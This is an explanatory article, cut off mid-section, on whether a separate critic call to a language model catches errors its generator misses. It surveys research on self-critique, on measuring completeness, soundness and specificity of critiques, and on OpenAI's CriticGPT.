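# Whether a critic pass catches errors that a language model's generator misses

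## What a critic pass is and why it could find missed errors

A critic pass is a separate call to a language model that looks for flaws in something a model has already produced. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a call is one request that sends it a prompt and returns text. The generator is the call that produces the original output, and the critic is the call that checks it. Both may run on the same model.

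Suppose a teacher asks a model for a multiple-choice question on quadratic equations. The generator writes a question about which number solves 2x² − 5x − 12 = 0, with the options −4, −3/2, 3/2 and 3. Its answer key marks 3/2, but the correct option is −3/2, because the generator lost a minus sign. The teacher opens a new session, pastes in the question, the options and the key, and asks for any errors. The critic puts 3/2 into the equation and gets −15 instead of 0. It then tries −3/2, gets 0, and reports that the key marks the wrong option.

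The critic gave a critique because it named the marked option and showed the sum that refutes it. If it had replied only "not acceptable", that would have been a verdict. The new session is a fresh context, meaning it does not contain the conversation in which the generator wrote the question. The wrong key is a natural error, one the model made by itself. A researcher testing the critic could instead create a planted error by taking a sound question and deliberately moving the key from −3/2 to 3/2. The critic would read the same text in both cases, but the error would have a different cause.

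### From critique models to doubts about self-correction

The current line of work goes back to 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). They aimed to help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that evaluators who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than evaluators who did not.

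Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critiques that no human had to read. They asked a model for harmful help, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. They then used fixed instructions to have the model identify what was harmful or illegal in its answer and rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds they trained a model on the final rewrites. The critique request went into the same conversation as the answer, so this critic had no fresh context.

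*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which one model drafts an answer, comments on it and revises it, up to four times, with no additional training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where GPT-4's score went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances.

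Within months, other research cast doubt on self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that accuracy on reasoning questions fell when models revised their answers without outside help. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the favourable results and found that some studies had used the correct answers to guide the revisions, while others had started from needlessly poor first prompts. The survey found no case of a model correcting itself from its own prompted feedback, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. These findings describe prompted models of that period, not a fixed limit. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training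 in verification.

### Why a second call could succeed

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer at the first attempt. In the example, the model wrote 3/2 into the key even though it was able to substitute 3/2 into the equation. There are several possible explanations, and more than one may apply in a given case.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. To solve a quadratic equation, the generator has to factorise it or apply a formula without making a sign error, while the critic can substitute the proposed answer into the equation. Saunders and colleagues gave this as a major reason to expect self-critique to work. They compared it to the distinction in complexity theory between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*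 (2026) extends the argument to chains of reasoning. The generator must find a series of valid inferences from the premises to the conclusion, but the critic only has to check each inference in the series it is given.

Plain facts have no such path, but they show a similar asymmetry. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to open models from four families, at two sizes each. The models learned to judge a stated fact correctly before they could produce it on request. One plausible reason is that judging a fact requires choosing between two tokens, while producing it requires choosing a sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary.

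Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, liken generating an answer and judging it to recall and recognition in human memory. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. Among the wrong answers, the probability the model had assigned to its words while generating did not predict which answers it would later reject, but its stated confidence predicted this fairly well. Judging a finished answer therefore seems to use information that producing it did not.

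Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object to the analogy with complexity theory on the grounds that a problem's formal difficulty should not matter to a system that works by approximate retrieval of text it has seen. They tested graph colouring, among other problems. In a correct colouring, no two linked points share a colour, so a short program can check one by looking at each link once. GPT-4, acting as critic, rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. That figure can't be used to judge current models, but it shows that a check that takes a program little computation may not be easy for a language model.

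A generator may also miss errors because it commits to an answer too early. Each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so a wrong start can lead to further errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. More than 95% of the time, the models began with "yes" or "no" before any working, and when that answer was wrong they went on to justify it with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

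Those percentages somewhat overstate how well a critic would do. The researchers had already picked out the claim to check, and it was always false, so the test did not measure whether the models would find the error in a full answer or leave sound statements alone. The generator also does not have to commit to an answer so early. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, errors disappeared on one of the three kinds of question and fell to 10% or less on the questions about primes.

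Even a generator that does its working first cannot check its output against text it has not yet written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal model of text generation in which early deviations raise the chance of later ones, and a check on a partial text cannot assess any property that depends on tokens still to come. When the generator wrote the exam question, it had no answer key to compare with it, but the critic has both the question and the key.

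The critic also works from a different prompt. A generator may have to write an engaging question at the right level with plausible wrong options, while the critic only has to look for faults. How the prompt describes those faults can greatly affect how many the critic finds. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models given a generic prompt found 31% of the premises missing from flawed arguments. With a prompt that listed types of error, they found 79% but also flagged 20% of flawless arguments. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but models then flagged half of the flawless arguments. The choice of prompt made little difference to how well models caught contradictions and fabrications.

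A fresh context may help further by removing the instructions and justifications that led to the output. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. The data do not establish that the fresh-session review was better than the single review in the original session.

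The last explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that a second call adds computation and another random draw, which can expose errors without any skill at criticism. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a question answered wrong once may be answered correctly the next time. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the errors in a second attempt are independent of those in the first. On average, the second attempt answers 16 of the 20 missed questions correctly, so it exposes at least 16 errors by disagreeing with the first. It also disagrees with 16 of the 80 correct answers.

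Stechly and colleagues found a related effect in a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 solved 5% of the puzzles in one attempt and 36 to 38% when a reliable program checked its answers and gave feedback for up to 15 rounds. When it got no feedback and kept guessing until the program accepted an answer, it solved 28% within 15 guesses and 42% within 25. Most of the gain came from having many guesses and a reliable checker. Kumaran and colleagues removed the randomness by having Gemma always choose the most probable token. Its accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after it judged and revised its answers, so luck cannot explain the rise, although extra computation might.

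### Why a second call could fail

The argument against a critic pass is that the generator and critic may share the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and therefore the same misconceptions. A second look may catch a slip such as a lost minus sign, but it is less likely to catch a misconception. Suppose the exam question had asked for a country's voting age, and most of the model's training text predated a change in the law. The generator marks the old age as correct, and the critic, drawing on the same weights, confirms it. The teacher then mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation.

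Experiments support this objection. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct trivia answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, it found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced that answer itself. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers during verification.

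Agreement between the two roles is therefore weak evidence of correctness, and may even be a sign of error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models, when judging their own output, confirmed that it had the property they had been prompted to produce. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had validated.

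Using a different model as the critic can still miss some of the generator's errors, because different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

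A critic can also report errors that don't exist. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct graph colourings. It typically claimed that two points of the same colour were linked when they were not. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers caught more errors than any other arrangement tested, but rejected 35% of the correct answers.

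*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) questions whether recognizing a good answer is always easier for a model than generating one, as the case for a critic pass assumes. People who can write a good proof can usually follow one, but the paper's hypothesis is that a model may be able to generate good output without a matching ability to understand it. Its experiments with text and images broadly supported this, though results varied between tasks.

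### Telling the explanations apart

A critic pass in a fresh context changes the task, the text in view, the prompt and the amount of computation at once, so we can't tell from the number of errors it finds why it succeeds when it does. To find out, experiments need to change one of these at a time.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than producing | Compare tasks with cheap and costly checks, holding calls and instructions equal | The critic's advantage is large for equations and small where checking means redoing the work |
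| The generator committed too early | Have the generator reason before it answers | Fewer errors remain for the critic to find |
| The prompt directs attention to faults | Put the critic's list of faults into the generator's prompt | The advantage shrinks or disappears |
| The earlier conversation exerts a pull | Use one review prompt in the original session and in a fresh one | The fresh session finds more |
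| The second call adds computation and a new draw | Run the generator again at equal cost, without mentioning faults, and compare answers | Disagreement exposes as many errors as the critic does |
| Generator and critic share a misconception | Repeat the generator on errors the critic passed | The same wrong answer keeps coming back |

Planted errors are a poor test of the last row because they don't arise from the model's own misconceptions. Gemma was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the experimenters supplied the wrong answers. Its d′, a measure of discrimination where zero means no ability to tell them apart, was 2.57 with plausible substitutes and 1.67 with its own answers. Some of that difference may come from question difficulty, since a model tends to err on hard questions. Even so, a critic that catches every answer key a researcher has changed may still miss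 errors in the keys that the generator got wrong by itself.

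## How completeness, soundness and specificity are judged

Testers judge a critic by comparing what it flagged with the real flaws. Completeness is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, and soundness is the share of its flags that point to real flaws. Many papers call these recall and precision. Specificity is how exactly a critique describes where the flaw is, what it is and why it is a flaw.

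### From counts to rates

When a critic gives one verdict per output, it can flag a flawed output (a true flag) or pass it (a false acceptance). It can also flag a good output (a false flag) or pass it (a correct pass). Three rates follow from these counts:

- Completeness = true flags ÷ (true flags + false acceptances)
- Soundness = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)
- Statistical specificity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false flags)

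Suppose a generator writes 1,000 exam questions, of which 200 are flawed, and a critic sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Good | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The critic flags 140 of the 200 flawed questions, so its completeness is 70%. It flags 220 questions in total, so its soundness is 140 ÷ 220, or 63.6%. It passes 720 of the 800 good questions, so its statistical specificity is 90%. Good questions make up 80% of the original set and 92.3% of the questions the critic passes, so the verifier gain is 12.3 percentage points.

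Now suppose a better generator writes only 50 flawed questions in 1,000, and the critic works as well as before. It flags 35 of the flawed questions and 95 of the 950 good ones. Completeness and statistical specificity stay at 70% and 90%. Because there are fewer flaws to find, soundness falls to 35 ÷ 130, or 26.9%, which means nearly three in four flags are false.

For this reason, soundness measured on a test set may not hold in ordinary use. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a hardware design language. Each pair had one buggy module and one correct one, and the models saw one module at a time. GPT-4.1 flagged 112 of the buggy modules and 67 of the correct ones, a soundness of 63%. If only one module in twenty were buggy, GPT-4.1's soundness would be about 8%.

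Papers often combine two rates into one score. F1 is the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness, an average that stays low if either is low. In the exam example, it drops from 66.7% to 38.9% when flawed questions become rarer. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of completeness and statistical specificity, and it is about 79% in both cases. This makes it useful for comparing critics across test sets, but a teacher can't use it to judge how many of the flags to believe.

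Papers also name the rates differently, depending on what they count as a "positive". Mahmud treats a buggy module as positive. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats correct code as positive, so its "false positive" is buggy code that the model accepted. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, also treats valid proofs as positive, so its "true negative rate" is completeness and its "true positive rate" is statistical specificity.

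When an output has several flaws, the tester has to count claims instead of outputs. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) splits a critique into individual claims. Its precision is the share of these claims that are factually right, and its recall is the share of the claims in a reference critique that the tested critique also makes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) computes recall in much the same way, but defines precision as the share of the critic's points that match a human critique. A true point that the human left out therefore counts in the critic's favour under the first definition of precision but against it under the second.

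### What makes a critique specific

Statistical specificity is the share of good outputs that a critic passes, which is unrelated to how specific its replies are. A critic that gives only verdicts may pass 90% of good outputs, but its replies have no specificity because it doesn't identify particular errors.

The critic's reply about the exam question with the lost minus sign was specific because it named the marked option and showed the failed substitution. The teacher could check the claim in a few seconds and knew what to correct. "There is a problem with the answer key" would also have been true, but vague.

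Saunders and colleagues built this requirement into their instructions for people writing critiques. Each critique had to cover a single issue and be as specific as possible, which ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better". Critique writers had to highlight the relevant part of the source passage if a summary left something out, and the statement itself if a summary contained a false one. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models fill in five fields for each flaw: its location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it violates and its severity. GPT-4 then sorted each entry into one of seven quality categories.

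One way to put a number on specificity is to take the true flags and work out the share that name the right place and the right reason:

- Specificity = true flags with the right place and reason ÷ all true flags

If 105 of the critic's 140 true flags in the first exam example met this standard, its specificity would be 75%. It would have correctly explained the flaw in 105 of the 200 flawed questions, or 52.5%, although its completeness by verdict alone is 70%.

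### Why one quality is not enough

A critic that flags everything has perfect completeness, but in the first exam example its soundness would be 20%, no better than picking questions at random, and its statistical specificity would be zero. A critic that flags only the ten most glaring errors may have perfect soundness, but it finds 5% of the flaws. Specificity alone is not enough either, because a critique can give an exact location and a detailed reason for a flaw that isn't there. GPT-4 did this when it named links that did not exist in a graph.

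In practice, critics tend either to miss errors or to reject correct work, depending on the task. In Mahmud's hardware test, eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Nearly all of them would have had excellent scores if the test had measured only completeness.

Several models showed the opposite pattern on mathematical proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passed 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 39% of invalid ones. Kong and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes of two other models. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. It was too strict in 94 of those 95 rejections, for instance treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid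 proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Which of the two is the better critic depends on whether missing an error does more harm than rejecting a valid proof.

### Where the list of true flaws comes from

To calculate any of these rates, testers must know which outputs are flawed. They can establish this ground truth by planting errors, collecting natural ones or asking experts to label outputs, but each method can distort the scores.

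A tester who plants an error knows where it is, what it replaced and why it is wrong, so completeness is easy to measure. Soundness is harder to measure because the output may also have flaws that nobody planted. Suppose a tester moves the answer key in a question that, by accident, also has two identical options. If a critic reports both problems, both reports are correct, but scoring them against the planted error alone gives the critic a soundness of 50%. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, acknowledges that this scoring rule may have counted some real defects as false flags.

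*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code review, handles unlisted flaws by reporting two figures. The first is the share of cases in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. The second is the share of all comments that either identify that defect or make some other valid suggestion. Under the second figure, a correct report of an unlisted bug no longer counts against the critic, but a valid suggestion about style earns as much credit as a bug report.

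Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The natural bugs were mistakes language models made while writing the code, and the planted ones were small automatic changes, such as a swapped operator. Across twelve models, the critics missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator changes one visible token, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. OpenAI's experience with CriticGPT shows that the result need not hold for errors that people plant carefully.

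Natural errors are the ones a critic will meet in use, but a list of them contains only those somebody has noticed. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and fixed by the maintainers over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents search the early-2025 versions for bugs. In every run, at most 8.1% of the agent's findings matched the list.

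Most of the findings that were not on the list were real, so this low score understates soundness. A panel of models checked a sample of findings by trying to demonstrate each bug, and it confirmed 84% of those not on the list. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings where both reached a verdict. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that found exactly the bugs the maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26 to 47%, because many of those fixes had not yet been made when the list closed.

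The list also affects completeness, because it includes only bugs that maintainers chose to fix. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, not of all the bugs in the code. Agents reported relatively more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. Some entries on the list may not be bugs. In a sample of 100, a human reviewer rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, but they agreed on only 6 rejections.

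A test program can also give the wrong label. Mahmud labeled a module buggy if it failed the test for its design in simulation. On inspection, 6 of the original 120 "buggy" modules had no error in their logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 times a critic appeared to miss a bug. They also made most models seem to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one generator. Mahmud removed the six pairs before calculating the main results.

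Answer keys need the same scrutiny. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model reviews each question and its official answer, and human experts then review the model's judgments. In a trial on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 98% of the questions that the model called invalid really were. A critic can therefore help correct the answer keys that testers use to judge critics, provided that someone else checks the questions it flags.

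Experts can label outputs that no program can test. Kong and colleagues had mathematicians with PhD-level training read 888 model-written proofs and distinguish fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The expert marked a sign confusion in step 5 as recoverable and an error in step 9 as fatal, because the proof never established that a shortest curve exists. If the expert had labeled only the first error, the label would not have shown why the proof fails.

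Experts may disagree, however. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. The reference labels for the medical questions drew on several clinicians. One clinician working alone identified the same error as the reference in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best model did so in 80%. The low human score could mean that the task is hard, or that doctors describe the same problem differently. In the second case, a critic may be marked down for an objection that another expert would have supported.

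### CriticGPT and the balance between finding and inventing flaws

OpenAI ran into most of these problems in 2024 when it trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the highly rated ones. The raters were missing subtle bugs, so OpenAI wanted a critic to help them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

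Most of the training data came from planted errors. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and explained it as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the altered function made several references to the same list instead of several separate lists, so editing one would change them all. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

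The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code without being told who had written them. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it identify the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain a fake problem, meaning one that the critic had invented?
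- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The first two questions correspond roughly to completeness and the next two to soundness. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The contractors' job was easier when they knew which bug had been inserted, and they agreed with each other more often. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even at finding natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people scored that comparison.

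McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs that a human rater had already caught in ChatGPT's code. On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use because the inserted bugs resembled the training data. However, the natural bugs were limited to those people had already found, and they were easier for humans to spot and less severe than the inserted ones.

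The 63% figure measures preference, not the share of bugs found, and it partly reflects style and general usefulness. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports 63%, but for how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers thought better human reviewers certainly existed, and noticed that some contractors did not know the relevant programming libraries.

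CriticGPT's main weakness was soundness. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the bug and the more likely it was to include a nitpick or an invented problem. The researchers controlled this with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of:

- Reward-model score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

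A larger modifier favoured longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but also contained more spurious claims. The researchers could raise the average number of criticised passages from two to five by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique often deleted some of its comments but seldom added their own. On natural bugs, these teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60% of comparisons. The teams' critiques were not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people helped mainly by removing bad comments.

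OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and a confident critique may have swayed the reviewer. About three-quarters of the flags did not reveal a problem that serious.

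Before the search was added, CriticGPT did relatively better on bugs that contractors had inserted than on natural ones, and it learned not to report kinds of error that they rarely inserted. The code samples were short, and the method assumed that a critic could point to an error in one place. On difficult competition problems, critiques did not significantly help people tell a working solution from a failing one.

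OpenAI's next code reviewer put soundness first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs, on the grounds that developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They express the value of showing a flag as:

- Chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

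Suppose a correct flag saves a teacher 30 minutes, checking any flag takes 5 minutes, and a false flag wastes another 5. In the first exam example, where 63.6% of flags are right, the teacher saves an average of about 12 minutes per flag. When soundness falls to 26.9%, the teacher loses an average of about half a minute per flag, even though the critic's completeness has not changed.

The best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends on who uses the flags. Trębacz and colleagues say that automatic checks used to train a code generator should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. For the reviewer that developers see, they report that code authors made changes after 52.7% of its comments. That is only a rough sign of soundness, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They also tested the reviewer on issues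 that people had already confirmed, and note that such a test cannot show whether new findings are correct.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might reject the exam question because the equation supposedly has no solution, when the actual error is in the answer key. Scoring only the verdict would credit the critic with catching the flaw, but a teacher who followed its advice would rewrite a sound equation and might leave the key unchanged.

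Kong and colleagues measured how much this matters for mathematical proofs. They had eleven model configurations judge the 888 expert-labelled proofs and explain any errors. The "rough" score used only the verdict. For the stricter score, another model compared the explanation with the expert's notes and counted an error as found only if the critic pointed to the same step, gave essentially the same reason and made a claim that the proof's text supported. This marking model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, and the researchers also used its marks to train a critic.

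The stricter method lowered balanced F1 by 9.0 points on average, from 66.8 to 57.8, and the score for detecting invalid proofs by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting fell from 73.3 to 55.1 on invalid proofs but stayed at 78.9 on valid ones, which have no error to explain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 under the stricter method, at 65.1.

The marking gives partial credit, so the fall of 12.3 points does not mean that 12.3% of the reasons were wrong. A correct rejection earns 1 point for a full match with the expert, 0.75 for finding the main error but missing lesser ones or adding minor false claims, and 0.5 for a poor match. A critic that rejected every invalid proof for the wrong reason would still score 50. The average loss could come from poor explanations of about a quarter of the invalid proofs, or from nearly complete explanations of about half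 of them.

Critics gave wrong reasons less often in hardware review. Mahmud examined all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly called a module buggy and found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Most of the strong critics' explanations were right, but Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset.

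Models did most of the grading in that audit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave higher marks to explanations from their own model family, by up to 9 points in Claude's case. Mahmud used a third model to settle disagreements and had a person check all 50 explanations labelled as false. The person confirmed that 48 of them were false.

When models are compared, skill at judging whether work is flawed also does not always match skill at explaining the flaw. On difficult science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. McAleese and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. They trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, then selected the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently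 wrong. Critics still found the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases.

Flawed reasoning is especially hard to notice when it leads to the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about its flaws, and asked models and human experts to find the error in each argument. The best model found it 40% of the time and the experts 26%, although the experts' low agreement suggests that some cases were ambiguous.

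## Measuring the gap between producing an answer and criticising it

Completeness and soundness describe only the critic. How much the output improves when someone acts on the critic's reports also depends on how good the generator was to begin with. Researchers have measured this improvement in three ways. Each uses the critic's judgment to choose which outputs to keep from a set, then compares those with the generator's ordinary output.

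### Generation, discrimination and critique on one scale

Saunders and colleagues wanted to compare three abilities of the same model: writing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed (discrimination), and naming the flaw (critique). The raw scores for these abilities have different units, so the researchers converted each into the quality of the answers it leads to:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
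- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model writes N answers to a question and keeps the one it rates least likely to be flawed.
- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes N answers and criticises each, and a person keeps the answer with the least serious valid criticism.

D − G measures how much the model's verdicts improve its output, and C − G measures how much its critiques do. D − C measures how much worse the model judges answers when it has to state the flaw.

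In the previous section's exam example, 80% of the generator's questions were good, and the critic flagged 70% of the flawed ones and 10% of the good ones. Suppose the generator writes two versions of every question, each with an independent 80% chance of being good. Both versions are good in 64% of pairs and both are flawed in 4%, so the choice matters only in the other 32%. If the teacher picks the version the critic didn't flag, and tosses a coin when it flags both or neither, the teacher gets the good version in 80% of those mixed pairs. G is 80%, and D is 64% + (0.80 × 32%), or 89.6%.

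To calculate C, suppose the teacher reads the critiques, dismisses every false flag, and acts on a true flag only when the critique explains the flaw correctly. The critic explained the flaw correctly for 52.5% of the flawed questions. The teacher then picks the good version in about 76% of mixed pairs, and C is 88.4%. This is 1.2 points below D because the critic detects some flaws that it can't explain. If it could explain every flaw it detects, C would be 91.2%, above D, because the teacher removes the false flags. A critique score above the discrimination score may therefore reflect the help of the person checking the critiques.

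Having the critic choose between answers to the same question also controls for question difficulty. Hard questions attract more errors, so a critic that merely detects difficulty will seem good at spotting errors in a mixed set of answers, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### What the 2022 experiment found

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a king, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

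Contractors called labelers supplied the training data by writing summaries and then criticising summaries that models had written. The researchers trained five models of differing capability, each on both tasks together, so that the critic would have access to whatever the summariser had learned. Otherwise, a failure to criticise could simply mean that the critic had learned less.

Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest models'. Even though the stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise, when one was flawed, the model that wrote it was more likely to produce a critique that labelers considered helpful. As models became more capable, their ability to criticise grew faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise. The pattern was less clear on four artificial tasks, such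 as putting words in alphabetical order, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a fundamental trend.

The critiques also helped people find flaws. In the hardest test, labelers wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and noted what the flaw was. Other labelers then looked for problems, either unaided or with eight critiques from the best model. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without, each give or take about five points.

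Labelers who see many suggestions might accept bad ones, so the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every criticism. They considered 71% valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, so most of the extra criticisms were valid.

On the common scale, both verdicts (D) and critiques (C) improved on the generator's ordinary answers, except where a model could not do the task at all. For summaries, D was higher than C. Critiques improved from the weakest model to the strongest, but the gap between D and C stayed about the same.

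This means a model may detect a flaw without putting it into words, just as a person can see at once that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog, yet struggle to say which features tell them apart. If the model is asked only to name flaws during a critic pass, it may therefore let through an answer that it would have marked as probably flawed if asked for a verdict.

One test let the model write eight critiques per answer, in case it just needed more attempts to find the right words. This raised its critique score but still seemed to leave it below the discrimination score. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Its accuracy improved as it searched through more critiques, but appeared to level off below the accuracy of its verdicts made without critiques.

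However, a higher discrimination score doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific error. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might be responding to the style of a particular labeler whose answers are often criticised. That would make its verdicts more accurate even if it had detected no flaw to report.

The difference also varied by task. D was higher than C on 3-SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a logical formula holds. C was higher than D for adding six-digit numbers and for answering questions about a passage. On these artificial tasks, a program checked whether each critique was valid, so critique had help that discrimination did not.

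### The generation-verification gap and verifier gain

Measuring critique in this way requires someone to check the critiques. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, needed a measure for a model that improves by training on its own best outputs, with nobody checking them. They defined the generation-verification gap as:

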